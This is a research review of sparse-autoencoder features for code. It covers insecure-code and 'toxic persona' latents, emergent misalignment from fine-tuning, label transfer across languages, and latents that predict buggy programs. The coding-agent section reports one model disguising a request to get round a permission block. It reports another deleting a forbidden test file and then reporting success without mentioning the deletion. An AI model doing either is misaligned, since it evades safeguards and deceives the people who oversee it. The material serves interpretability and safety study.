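As with the code-error latent, these are a few chosen examples, without a count of misses or false alarms.

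A single latent also seems unlikely to represent all insecure code. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) trained probes to tell safe from vulnerable code for five types of flaw. The probes were 71% to 87% accurate. The best layer was between 9 and 11 for four types and the final layer for the fifth, faulty checking of security certificates. Probes on 960 individual attention heads reached at least 65% accuracy for that fifth type, but none did for path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder. A dictionary for one layer could represent some of these flaws well and others badly.

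Vocabulary is a further complication, because some security flaws depend on a single function name. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) gives the example of calling C's `gets` instead of the safer `fgets`. It also describes a direction in Llama 3.1 8B along which tokens of a secure Python function register as secure and tokens of an insecure one as insecure. A direction that represents notorious function names could produce much the same pattern.

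### Insecure code and the "toxic persona" latent

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with a vulnerable program. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE to find what such training changes. They trained the SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, with 136 billion tokens from the pretraining distribution. The SAE has 2.1 million latents, with 64 active at each token. They used it in four steps.

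1. They ran the original model and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts about matters such as health, money and power, and calculated how much each latent's average activation had changed.
2. They ranked the latents by their average increase across nine misaligned models, most of them trained on bad advice rather than code, and kept 1,000 candidates.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of the answers incoherent.
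4. They read the passages on which these ten latents fire most strongly.

The researchers number the strongest of the ten latents 10, because it had the tenth-largest increase, and call it the toxic persona latent. In web text, it fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen joking about the mansions they had fired at. In chats, it fires on prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by asking it to play a character, such as a career counsellor with no ethics. Several of the other nine fire on sarcasm, and none of the ten labels mentions code.

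Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. It recommended more illegal acts but didn't make more factual errors. Subtracting the direction suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned models, including those trained on insecure code. The subtraction result is stronger evidence because the researchers had selected the latents for their effect when added.

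The latent's activation also rose with less bad training data than it took to change the answers. In training sets of 6,000 examples, it increased substantially when 5% of the programs were insecure, while misaligned answers appeared only at 75%. For health advice, the activation again rose at 5%, and misaligned answers appeared at 25%.

The study therefore connects code to a latent for prose through training. The researchers measured the latent's activation mainly on conversations, which doesn't show whether it activates when a model reads an insecure program. A variant of the first step comes closer to testing this by using the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 latents whose activation rose most. If this holds for the programs alone, the toxic persona latent does become more active on code.

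Another experiment counts against a simple link between the latent and security flaws. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, a dataset of human-written code from real projects. This training hardly activated the toxic persona latent, and it caused almost no misalignment once the researchers excluded models with too many incoherent answers. The latent may depend on signs of bad intent that are present in the synthetic programs but not in ordinary mistakes. However, the comparison is imperfect because training on human-written data made the models incoherent after only 5 to 10 steps.

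After retraining, a model can also give few misaligned answers but still write insecure code. The researchers took the model trained on insecure code and retrained one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice. After 35 steps, the health advice had reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%. But at the end of retraining, that copy was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy retrained on secure code. A low reading on the toxic persona latent would therefore not reliably indicate that a model writes secure code.

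### Labels for the same sentence in two scripts

Neither of these studies tested whether labels written from prose remain accurate for code. The closest controlled study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), uses natural languages. Karne chose Serbian because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A program can convert one script to the other without loss, so the two versions of a sentence differ only in their characters.

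Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts, along with paraphrases, and ran them through Gemma 3 27B. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope 2 and had 16,384 latents for each layer. If A and B are the sets of latents active at the last token of two sentences, their overlap (the Jaccard index) is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

| Pair of sentences | Average overlap across layers |
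|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in two scripts | 0.73 |
| English sentence and its English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Same sentence in Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

If two sentences each have 15 active latents, an overlap of 0.39 means they share about eight, and 0.13 means they share three or four. The overlap between English and the Russian paraphrase peaked at 0.57 in the lower middle layers. Many latents therefore seem to respond to the same meaning in different languages, which is evidence for carry-over in the sense that the same latents fire.

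Karne then tested labels on latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. A separate model removed any latent whose label described the form of the text instead of its content. If a remaining label is correct, its latent should fire on every version of the sentence, so each failure to fire counts as a miss.

| Version of the sentence | Misses, layer 16 | Misses, layer 53 |
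|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents missed the Serbian sentences about four times as often as the English paraphrases. One latent labelled "political leaders" missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence about a president's advice to developing countries. Karne checked a sample of the labels by hand and found them mostly accurate for the examples they were based on, so someone reading those examples would not notice the problem.

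The measured gap between English and Serbian is probably too large, because Karne selected latents that fired on English and Russian. The comparison between Serbian's Latin and Cyrillic scripts doesn't have this bias, and the Cyrillic version had 1.35 times as many misses as the Latin version at layer 53. The dictionaries were also very sparse, with 10 to 20 active latents per token, so some misses may have occurred because a related latent fired instead.

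The study implies that, for code, a high overlap between sets of latents doesn't guarantee that any single label is accurate. It also suggests testing several layers, since the gap between the scripts was negligible at layer 16. Its results don't show how large the gap between prose and code will be. Karne suggests that labels fail more often on forms that are rare in training text, and Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages. Popular programming languages are probably much more common in the training data of current models, so if rarity were the only factor, the gap should be smaller for Python.

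Turning prose into code also differs from rewriting it in another script, because no program can convert a paragraph about sorting into a sorting function without adding or losing something. If a latent for sorting fires on the paragraph but not on the function, either the latent doesn't carry over or the two texts express slightly different concepts.

### Latents read on coding agents' transcripts

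Despite these uncertainties, Anthropic already uses such labels to interpret how its models behave as coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on that model, describes an episode in which software blocked an earlier version of the model from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get round it by disguising the request. Latents for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active in episodes of this kind. Anthropic concluded that the earlier versions involved were aware that their actions were deceptive.

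In another episode, Anthropic told the model to make five failing tests pass without modifying test files. The model's fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted the file containing that test and reported success without mentioning the deletion. A latent related to "self-aware rule breaking" fired during the deletion.

The same episode shows how a dictionary can miss something. Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, which describes activations in words. On about 10% of the tokens, its descriptions mentioned somebody grading the work, though the model never wrote about grading. Anthropic found no matching latent and suspects that the dictionary was too small to learn one. It didn't test whether the hidden references to a grader affected what the model did.

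The dictionary also can't cleanly test which features carry over from prose. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, Anthropic trained the SAE on a version of the model from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The summary lists latents for "unsafe/risky code patterns" and "rootkit/backdoor", which resemble those from 2024. Failure First's *Mythos System Card Analysis* adds that latents for unsafe and risky code fired as the model took forbidden actions. If they also fired when the model deleted a test file, which is forbidden in that task but isn't insecure code, they respond to more than their label describes.

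A transcript mixes instructions, reasoning, commands, code and output, which makes it hard to tell what a latent is responding to. In one episode, a model deleted a test after arguing in English that removing a file is different from modifying one. A latent that fires during the deletion may be responding to that argument rather than to the command. To check, one could replay the episode with the same command, first with an instruction that allows the deletion, then with the original instruction but without the English reasoning. A latent for rule breaking should stop firing when the deletion is allowed and keep firing when only the reasoning is removed.

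Researchers can use logs to test what a latent responds to. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a keyword search to check two latents on transcripts of a game. One fired on duplicate messages, which earned the agent a small reward, and the other on duplicate diary entries, which earned none. A coding agent's log also records deleted files, refused permissions and failed tests, so researchers can check the labels of some latents against these events instead of words.

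### English inside code

When a latent fires on code, it is hard to rule out English words as the cause, because programs are full of English, much of which has no effect on what they do. In another episode from the system card, Anthropic told the model not to use macros. The model used them anyway and put the line `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script. The script never uses this variable, so the line is only a false statement in English. A latent for dishonesty that fired on it could be responding to ordinary language.

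| Part of a program | How to remove the English | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | Delete them | None |
| Docstrings (descriptions at the start of functions) | Delete them | None, unless the program reads them |
| Names chosen by the programmer | Replace them consistently with names such as `a1` | Normally none |
| Messages and other text in quotation marks | Replace the text | Changes the output |
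| Keywords and library names, such as `while` and `execute` | Only by changing the language or the library | Changes or breaks the program |
| Operators, brackets and indentation | They contain no English | None |

If a latent stops firing after the first three edits, it probably depended on English words. If it keeps firing, something that remains must be causing it, possibly a keyword or library name. But for some concepts, these edits remove more than vocabulary.

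```
def check(user, password):
    # compare with the stored password
    return user.password == password
```

```
def f1(a1, a2):
    return a1.a3 == a2
```

The first function compares unencrypted passwords, which is a security flaw. The second does the same thing, but nothing in it indicates that the values are passwords, so a reader could not see the flaw. Even a latent that represents password handling perfectly should not activate on the second function. Renaming is therefore a fair test only for concepts that can be recognized from the code's structure alone, such as sorting a list or writing past the end of a buffer.

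### An experiment to separate shared words from shared concepts

No study described here runs all three tests on the same latents. SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, is a suitable concept for doing so. Renaming does not remove the flaw, as this function shows.

```
def f1(a1, a2):
    a3 = "k"
    return a1.execute("SELECT * FROM t1 WHERE c1 = '" + a2 + "'")
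```

If `a2` comes from a user, the user can type a quotation mark followed by a command. Changing `a3` to `a2` in the second line makes the function safe, because a fixed value then replaces the user's text before the query runs. The two versions differ by only one digit, so a latent for `execute`, SQL or joining strings should respond equally to both.

The prose pair should be just as close, as in "The site pastes whatever a visitor types into its query" and "The site pastes a fixed word into its query". Each of the four texts also needs a version with security words. In code, these can go in a comment such as "open to SQL injection", which would be false in the safe version. The experiment needs many such sets covering several types of flaw, with results reported separately for each type because the results of the probes above varied by type.

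The firing test then compares how often a latent fires on each kind of text. Here are made-up results for three latents.

| Text | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, flaw, security words | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Prose, flaw, plain words | 10% | 80% | 75% |
| Prose, no flaw, security words | 85% | 10% | 15% |
| Prose, no flaw, plain words | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Code, flaw, security words | 90% | 85% | 80% |
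| Code, flaw, neutral names | 5% | 75% | 10% |
| Code, no flaw, security words | 85% | 10% | 70% |
| Code, no flaw, neutral names | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the neutral programs, the flaw raises the firing rate by 70 percentage points for latent B, but by 5 for C and 0 for A. All three fire on at least 80% of the insecure programs with comments, so they would all seem to carry over if tested only on ordinary code. Latent A follows words in both prose and code. Latent C follows the concept in prose but mainly words in code, a change that an experiment with prose alone would not reveal.

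Where researchers read the latent also matters. Karne used the last token of each sentence, but the flaw in this function appears mid-line. It is safer to take the highest activation from the user's variable to the end of the statement, with spans of equal length in the safe and insecure versions.

For the label test, a language model writes each label from prose examples only, then uses it to predict where the latent fires in new prose and in the neutral programs. The new prose serves as the baseline because the label was written to fit the original examples and would score too well on them. If misses rise from 10% on new prose to 12% on code, the label carries over well. If they rise to 60%, the label should be marked as applying to prose only.

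The steering test adds the latent's direction to the model's activations while the model describes a login page in prose, then again while it writes a database function. The steering strength needs to be tuned separately for each task. Wang and colleagues limited incoherent answers to 10%, and a similar limit for code could allow at most 10% of programs to fail to parse. Adding random latents from the same layer at the same strength shows how often any disturbance produces a flaw.

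Researchers can score the programs by running each one with a malicious input and checking whether the injected command reaches the database. They should count flaws and security words separately. A latent that only promotes security words might produce safe functions with names like `socket_backdoor`, whereas a latent for the flaw should produce vulnerable functions even when every name is neutral.

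## Between programming languages and between models

A `for` loop looks much the same in Python and Rust.

```
for x in xs:
    total += x
```

```
for x in xs {
    total += x;
}
```

A language model could represent loops in Python and Rust with one feature or with a separate feature for each language. If it uses one feature, a latent tested on Python should also work on Rust. Separate features would require new labels and tests for every language. Two different models may also represent loops in the same way or differently.

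No published study seems to have used an SAE to settle whether features carry over between programming languages. A direction that corrects type predictions in Python can do the same in TypeScript, but it came from averaged activations, not from an SAE. Most of the other evidence on code comes from studies of neurons.

### Neurons that respond to one language

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, looked for language-specific neurons in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used eleven languages from GitHub, including HTML, and English from Wikipedia. Their measure, which comes from research on natural languages, starts with the share of tokens in each language z on which a neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing these shares by their sum gives values p_z that add up to 1, with the entropy

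H = −Σ p_z log p_z

With base-2 logarithms, the entropy H ranges from 0 for a neuron active in only one language to about 3.6 for one equally active in all twelve. The default method keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, if they are active on enough tokens (55.4% in Llama 3.1) of at least one language. Kargaran and colleagues instead took an equal number for each language, about 400 at the default settings. A neuron can be selected for more than one language.

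They then set the selected neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text in each language. In Llama 3.1, zeroing a language's neurons usually harmed prediction in that language more than in others. The method also selected neurons for Java and C#, but zeroing them harmed prediction in other languages almost as much. Kargaran and colleagues attribute this to the two languages' similarity to others, because the model's activations for Java and C# programs align especially well with its activations for the same programs in other languages. In CodeLlama, only English had clearly effective neurons of its own.

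Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, did find Java neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using a different measure. When they tried the entropy measure, switching off its Java neurons slightly improved the model's Java. They replaced it with a score that also considers the neuron's effect on the model's predictions:

s(n, L) = average of |a| × |∂loss/∂a| over programs in language L

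Here *a* is the activation of neuron *n*, and the second factor estimates how much the prediction loss would change if *a* changed slightly. A neuron that fires on Java without affecting the predictions therefore gets a low score. A neuron counts as specific to a language only if its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its next-highest score.

The table shows the percentage of programming problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved in at least one of three attempts after the researchers switched off different sets of neurons.

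| Neurons switched off | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.39 | 46.34 | 34.76 | 40.85 |
| 1,008 Java neurons | 27.44 | 45.12 | 35.32 | 45.73 |
| 1,008 random neurons | 51.22 | 45.73 | 27.44 | 36.59 |
| 4,656 Python neurons | 36.58 | 7.93 | 26.83 | 9.15 |
| 4,656 random neurons | 40.24 | 37.80 | 31.10 | 37.20 |
| 315 Go neurons | 49.39 | 44.51 | 4.27 | 43.90 |
| 315 random neurons | 53.66 | 48.17 | 32.93 | 42.68 |

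The Java result is consistent with the earlier study, because Yin and colleagues tested C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript but not C#, so a neuron shared by Java and C# would count as specific to Java. Whether a neuron counts as language-specific therefore depends on which languages are compared, and also on the model. Removing the Python neurons nearly destroyed Llama's JavaScript performance, but the equivalent change in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lowered the JavaScript score only from 98.17% to 96.95%.

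### Which layers the languages share

Both studies also looked at which layers of a model represent what programming languages have in common, and their results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, are directly comparable. Yin and colleagues averaged each program's activations over its tokens and compared versions of the same program in different languages. Cosine similarity was highest, or close to it, in layers 8 to 15, and a probe for syntax-tree node types was least accurate at layer 9, so they call layers 8 to 15 the concept layers. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the concept layers were 31 to 43.

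Kargaran and colleagues found most of their selected neurons in layers 0 to 4 and a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. Neurons selected for only one programming language were mainly in layers 29 to 31. All three groups lie outside the concept layers, so the studies agree that processing is more language-specific near the model's input and output than in its lower-middle layers.

In the upper half of the model, Yin and colleagues found that similarity between languages gradually falls, while Kargaran and colleagues found that alignment keeps rising until close to the last layer. They used different measures, which may explain the disagreement. Alignment is the share of programs that are more similar to their own translation than to any other program, whereas Yin and colleagues averaged the similarity of translations alone. For example, if the similarity between translations fell from 0.95 in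 a middle layer to 0.80 in a later one, while the similarity between unrelated programs fell from 0.96 to 0.60, alignment would rise because programs would now be more similar to their translations than to unrelated programs.

Kargaran and colleagues also converted intermediate activations directly into next-token probabilities. When CodeLlama was translating a Java loop into Rust, words such as "range" and "until" appeared where Rust uses `..` for a range of numbers. Neither word is a keyword in either language, which hints at a shared representation of ranges. However, this is one example, and the words may reflect only the model's English vocabulary.

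### Two languages in two models

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, July 2026) compares Python and Rust in two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. It covers 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, mostly keywords and built-in functions or types. For each concept, it extracts a circuit, which here is just a set of neurons.

1. Write prompts that use the concept in many contexts, along with control prompts where its keyword appears in a comment, a string or a variable name.
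2. Record the output of every layer's neuron block at the last token, and count a neuron as active if its absolute value is above 0.5.
3. Let A be the set of neurons active in every context that uses the concept, and B the corresponding set for the control prompts.
4. Keep the neurons in A that are not in B, and calculate their share of A, called the concept fraction.

If A has 400 neurons and 360 of them are also in B, the circuit has 40 neurons and the concept fraction is 0.10.

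The concepts with high fractions were largely the same in both models. The Spearman correlation between the models, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. But the fractions peaked later in Qwen (at about layer 19 for Python and 17 for Rust) than in DeepSeek (at layers 6 to 7 for both). Wilam reports a gap of 12 to 13 layers for both languages, although these rounded peaks imply only 10 to 11 for Rust. The gap is large relative to the models' depth, since Qwen has 28 layers and DeepSeek has 32.

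The location of DeepSeek's peak is less certain than the agreement on concepts. Wilam plots circuit sizes by layer for six Python keywords, and DeepSeek's circuits for these keywords are nearly empty until layers 10 to 12. A high fraction at layer 6 may therefore come from only a few neurons. The fixed threshold of 0.5 could also shift the peaks if activations grow at different rates in the two models.

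Wilam then measured how many neurons the Python and Rust circuits share, as a fraction of the smaller circuit.

| Concept | Same keywords in both languages | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | yes | 0.525 | 0.340 |
| Branching | yes | 0.517 | 0.271 |
| Return | yes | 0.503 | 0.177 |
| Type definition | no | 0.434 | 0.146 |
| Loop control, such as `break` | yes | 0.330 | 0.289 |
| Module import | no | 0.250 | 0.129 |
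| Function definition | no | 0.149 | 0.038 |

Loops share the most neurons between the two languages in both models, but shared keywords may be part of the reason. In Qwen, each of the four concepts with the same keywords in both languages shares more neurons than any of the three with different keywords. Removing B should exclude neurons that respond to a keyword alone, but it may miss neurons that respond to a keyword only when code surrounds it.

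Wilam counts any overlap above 0.10 as sharing, regardless of circuit size. But if the larger circuit contains 30% of a layer's neurons, a random smaller circuit would overlap with it by 0.30 on average. The causal evidence for loops is also limited. In Qwen on Python, the only combination tested by switching off the circuit, the effect was clear and specific for `while` but only marginal for `for`.

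Neurons are weaker evidence than latents mainly because of superposition. Suppose a model represents Python loops by the direction (0.71, 0.71) and Rust loops by (0.71, −0.71). At a strength of 1, both neurons exceed the threshold for both languages, so the circuits overlap completely even though the directions are perpendicular. A dictionary with a latent for each direction would show that the model distinguishes the two kinds of loop. Changing a neuron also tends to affect unrelated concepts, which is why *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) used latents to study natural languages.

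Latents can also mislead in the opposite direction when a dictionary splits one feature into a Python latent and a Rust latent. Wilam avoided SAEs because separately trained dictionaries have no built-in correspondence between their latents.

### Latents shared between natural languages

Research on natural languages provides the SAE evidence that is missing for code. Brinkmann and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. For each of 23 languages, they trained probes for grammatical properties such as gender, number and tense, then found the 32 latents with the most influence on each probe. Up to half of these latents were shared between languages for the same property. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

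In Llama 3, removing every latent that was influential in at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it almost as much, to 64%. Steering with a single latent often changed the number, tense or gender of a translation, but it sometimes produced nonsense.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found other latents that are specific to one natural language. Removing them harmed the model's performance in that language and left the others almost unaffected. A model can therefore have shared latents for grammar alongside separate latents for individual languages. For code, it might have one latent for loops across programming languages and another for Rust.

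An SAE's training text could exaggerate how many features languages share. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs mostly on English, so constructions in rarer languages had little chance of getting their own latents. A public SAE could likewise make Rust look similar to Python if it was trained on little Rust.

### Swapping the values of shared latents

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether latents that fire in two languages are interchangeable. They had five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solve school mathematics problems in six natural languages, and kept only the problems that a model solved in all six. They then took the activations at corresponding distances from the end of two solutions to the same problem and replaced the values of the shared latents in one with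 those from the other:

x′ = x + Σ (uⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ

The sum covers the latents active in both solutions. Latent j has value zⱼ in the solution being changed and uⱼ in the other. The formula leaves the reconstruction error and all other latents unchanged. The table shows how often this edit changed the model's most likely next token at the end of its reasoning, with ranges across layers.

| Model | Active latents shared | Next token changed |
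|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87% to 96% | 18% to 63% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11% to 62% | 17% to 36% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13% to 51% | 13% to 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% to 6% | 9% to 18% |

Gemma shares almost all its active latents between languages, but swapping their values often changes its output. A direct comparison with Llama is unfair because a swap alters more than 110 latents in Gemma but fewer than ten in Llama. Bogdanov and Huang therefore divided the change in next-token probabilities by the number of latents swapped, after subtracting the change caused by swaps within one language.

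They also trained a second kind of SAE, with an extra term that rewards similar latents for the same problem in any language. Its activations were more similar across languages at nearly every layer of every model. Swaps became less disruptive at every layer tested in both Qwen models, but more disruptive at all 16 layers in Gemma. Similar activations are therefore not enough to show that latents are interchangeable.

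The same caution applies to code, which Bogdanov and Huang did not test. The latents they found to be most consistently shared included ones for the ends of sentences and for phrases that introduce an answer. The equivalents between programming languages might be latents for closing brackets and the ends of statements. These could produce a high overlap even without any shared representation of what the program does.

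### One dictionary for several models

Comparing latents between models is harder because latent 412 in one dictionary has no connection with latent 412 in another. Researchers can match latents that fire on the same text, but many latents have no good match. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, instead trained one dictionary for four base models with about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. This required solving four problems.

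| Problem | Solution |
|---|---|
| Tokenisers split text differently | Divide the text into windows that end at a token boundary in every model, and use the activation at the last token of each window |
| Activations differ in length | Give each model its own encoder and decoder |
| Models with large activations could dominate the choice of latents | Rescale each model's scores before adding them up |
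| Users may want to run only one model | Let a single model choose the latents half of the time during training |

If aₘ is the list of latent scores from model m, the SAE keeps the k latents with the largest totals in

Σ aₘ / ‖aₘ‖

Each model's selected latents have to reconstruct its own activation and, after rescaling, the other models' activations. The models share a numbered list of latents and their labels, but each has its own direction for every latent.

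When latents were selected separately for each model, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained on one model each. Its latent activations were 1.8 times as strongly correlated between models as those of SAEs trained separately and then matched. Ognev and colleagues could also add a new model and keep the existing labels by training only that model's encoder and decoder.

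These results show that one set of latents can describe several models well. They are weaker evidence that the models developed the same features independently, because the training rewards agreement.

Two further problems could arise with code. If one tokeniser treats `):` as one token and another splits it into `)` and `:`, the window ends after the colon, so the activation at the lone `)` never reaches the SAE. And if Wilam's result holds, the best layer for code may be late in one model and early in another, so researchers would need to choose a layer for each model separately.

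### The missing experiment

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test for programming languages in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*. They used one public SAE to match programs that solve the same problem in seven languages. They averaged each latent's activation over a program's tokens, gave more weight to latents that fire on few programs, and ranked the candidates by similarity. The table gives their results with Gemma 2 9B and a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 latents. Both scores rise as the correct programs rank nearer the top, to a maximum of 1.

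| What the method compares | Mean reciprocal rank | Precision in the top six |
|---|---|---|
| Words, weighted by rarity | 0.468 | 0.745 |
| Latents, weighted by rarity | 0.464 | 0.732 |
| Raw activations | 0.454 | 0.680 |
| Latents, unweighted | 0.449 | 0.673 |
| Random directions, weighted by rarity | 0.417 | 0.627 |

For matching programs across languages, latents did slightly better than raw activations but no better than words, because the programs use the same names in different languages. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, their mean reciprocal rank was slightly below that of raw activations. Latents were much more useful for matching mathematical statements written in very different-looking notations, so renaming every variable in the programs might give a clearer result. But even perfect matching would not identify a latent for loops or show how the model uses it.

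A direct test would involve training one SAE on equal amounts of code from several programming languages, so that no language is too rare to get its own latents. It would then use parallel programs with different variable names, and run tests to confirm that the programs do the same thing. The programs also need to separate loops from the word `for`, which Rust also uses outside loops.

| Code | Contains `for` | Is a loop |
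|---|---|---|
| Python: `for x in xs:` | yes | yes |
| Rust: `for x in xs {` | yes | yes |
| Rust: `while i < n {` | no | yes |
| Rust: `impl Display for Point {` | yes | no |

A shared loop latent should fire on the first three lines but not the last.

The swap needs more care than in the mathematics study. If a latent has a value of 2 on both a Python loop and a Rust loop, exchanging the values changes nothing, whatever the latent represents. The two programs should therefore differ in the property being tested. For example, a Rust function could end with `if x < 0 {` outside any loop, where `break` is not allowed. Researchers would set the latent to its value at the same point inside a Python loop and measure the probability of `break`. They would repeat this with a value from a Rust loop and with random latents, then calculate

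T = (c − r) / (s − r)

where c, s and r are the probabilities of `break` with the Python value, the Rust value and the random latents. If these are 17%, 21% and 1%, T is 0.8, so the Python value has 80% of the effect of the Rust value. If s is close to r, the latent has no effect on `break` even within Rust, and T is meaningless.

The dictionary may instead contain separate latents for Python loops and Rust loops, with directions dⱼ and dₖ. Researchers could then replace one with the other while the model writes Python:

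x′ = x + zⱼ(dₖ − dⱼ)

If the model still writes a valid Python loop after a Rust loop latent replaces the Python one, the two latents are interchangeable in that context, and the dictionary has probably split one feature into two. If the model starts adding braces and semicolons, the second latent represents Rust as well as loops. Researchers can distinguish these outcomes with a parser, using random replacements of the same size as a control.

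## Predicting and correcting faulty code

The code-error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on many kinds of bug, and clamping it changes how the model continues a program. If other models have similar latents, developers could use them to flag programs that are probably wrong, or to steer the model toward writing better ones. Both uses are easy to check by running tests, which can show whether a flagged program fails and whether steering fixed it.

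### An alarm for wrong programs

Tahimic and Cheng looked for latents of both kinds in Gemma-2-2b, using the Gemma Scope dictionaries and MBPP, a set of about 1,000 short Python problems. Each prompt contains a problem description, three test cases and a comment that introduces the solution. The model answers at temperature 0, so it always picks the most probable next token. They used half of the problems to choose latents, 10% to set thresholds and steering strengths, and 40% for the final measurements.

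They read the latents at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code, and discarded latents that fire on more than 2% of general text. To find latents that predict the outcome, they calculated a t-statistic:

t = (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₀²/N₀)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the latent's activation, N is the number of problems, and the subscripts mark the two outcomes. To find latents for steering, they used a separation score, which is the share of one group on which the latent fires minus the same share for the other group. They searched all 26 layers and, for right and for wrong programs, kept the latent with the highest score of each kind.

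The best scores are less impressive than they look. The means and standard deviations cover only non-zero activations, but N counts every problem. If a latent fires on a quarter of each group, counting every problem halves the standard error and doubles t, so the best t-statistic would be 2.84 instead of 5.68. That latent was also selected from roughly 400,000, before filtering. The best separation scores were 0.22 and 0.20, whereas a latent that fired on every problem in one group and none in the other would score 1.

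On the final problems, the latent for incorrect programs had an F1 of 0.821 and the latent for correct programs 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no matching representation of correctness. They suggest using the first latent to flag programs for developers to review.

However, an alarm that always sounds would do slightly better. The model passes 29.9% of the problems and fails 70.1%, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 2 × 0.701 / 1.701, or 0.824. The reported percentages all fit 116 right programs and 272 wrong ones, which makes it possible to work out what each latent did. (The paper doesn't list these counts, and the true split may differ slightly.)

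| Latent for | Programs flagged | Of these, flagged correctly | F1 | F1 if it flagged everything | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs | 381 of 388 | 268 | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.04 |
| Right programs | 265 of 388 | 96 | 0.504 | 0.460 | 0.20 |

The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

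TP and FP are the numbers of programs flagged correctly and incorrectly, and TN and FN are the numbers left unflagged correctly and incorrectly. By this measure, the latent that Tahimic and Cheng dismissed is the more informative of the two. It leaves 123 programs unflagged, and 103 of them (84%) are faulty, compared with 70% of all programs. The latent that supposedly detects errors leaves only seven programs unflagged, and four of those are faulty.

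Tuning for F1 encourages this kind of alarm when most programs fail. As with the token lists for loop headers, flagging another group raises F1 if the group's share of wrong programs is more than half the current F1, here about 41%. Almost any group exceeds that share when 70% of all programs are wrong, so a threshold tuned for F1 will tend to flag nearly everything.

The latents seem to carry a weak signal. Both had an AUROC of about 0.6, and with this many programs the 95% interval is about 0.54 to 0.66, which excludes chance (0.5). But the signal can't come from a bug in the program, because the program doesn't exist yet when the researchers read the latent. It can only reflect the prompt, perhaps whether the problem is of a kind the model often gets wrong. The latent for wrong programs promotes tokens that are mostly spellings of "none". Tahimic and Cheng take the foreign words among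 these tokens as a sign that the latent mixes meanings, but at least one is Japanese for "none".

The same point explains a result that they present as evidence of robustness. When they raised the temperature from 0 to 1.4, so that the model chose less probable tokens more often, the alarm's F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986. Temperature affects only how the model samples its answer, so the activation at the last token of the prompt stays the same and the latent can't have become a better detector. The number of failures does change, and an alarm that always sounds reaches 0.986 when about 97% of programs fail. The F1 of the latent for correct programs also fell, as expected if correct programs became rare.

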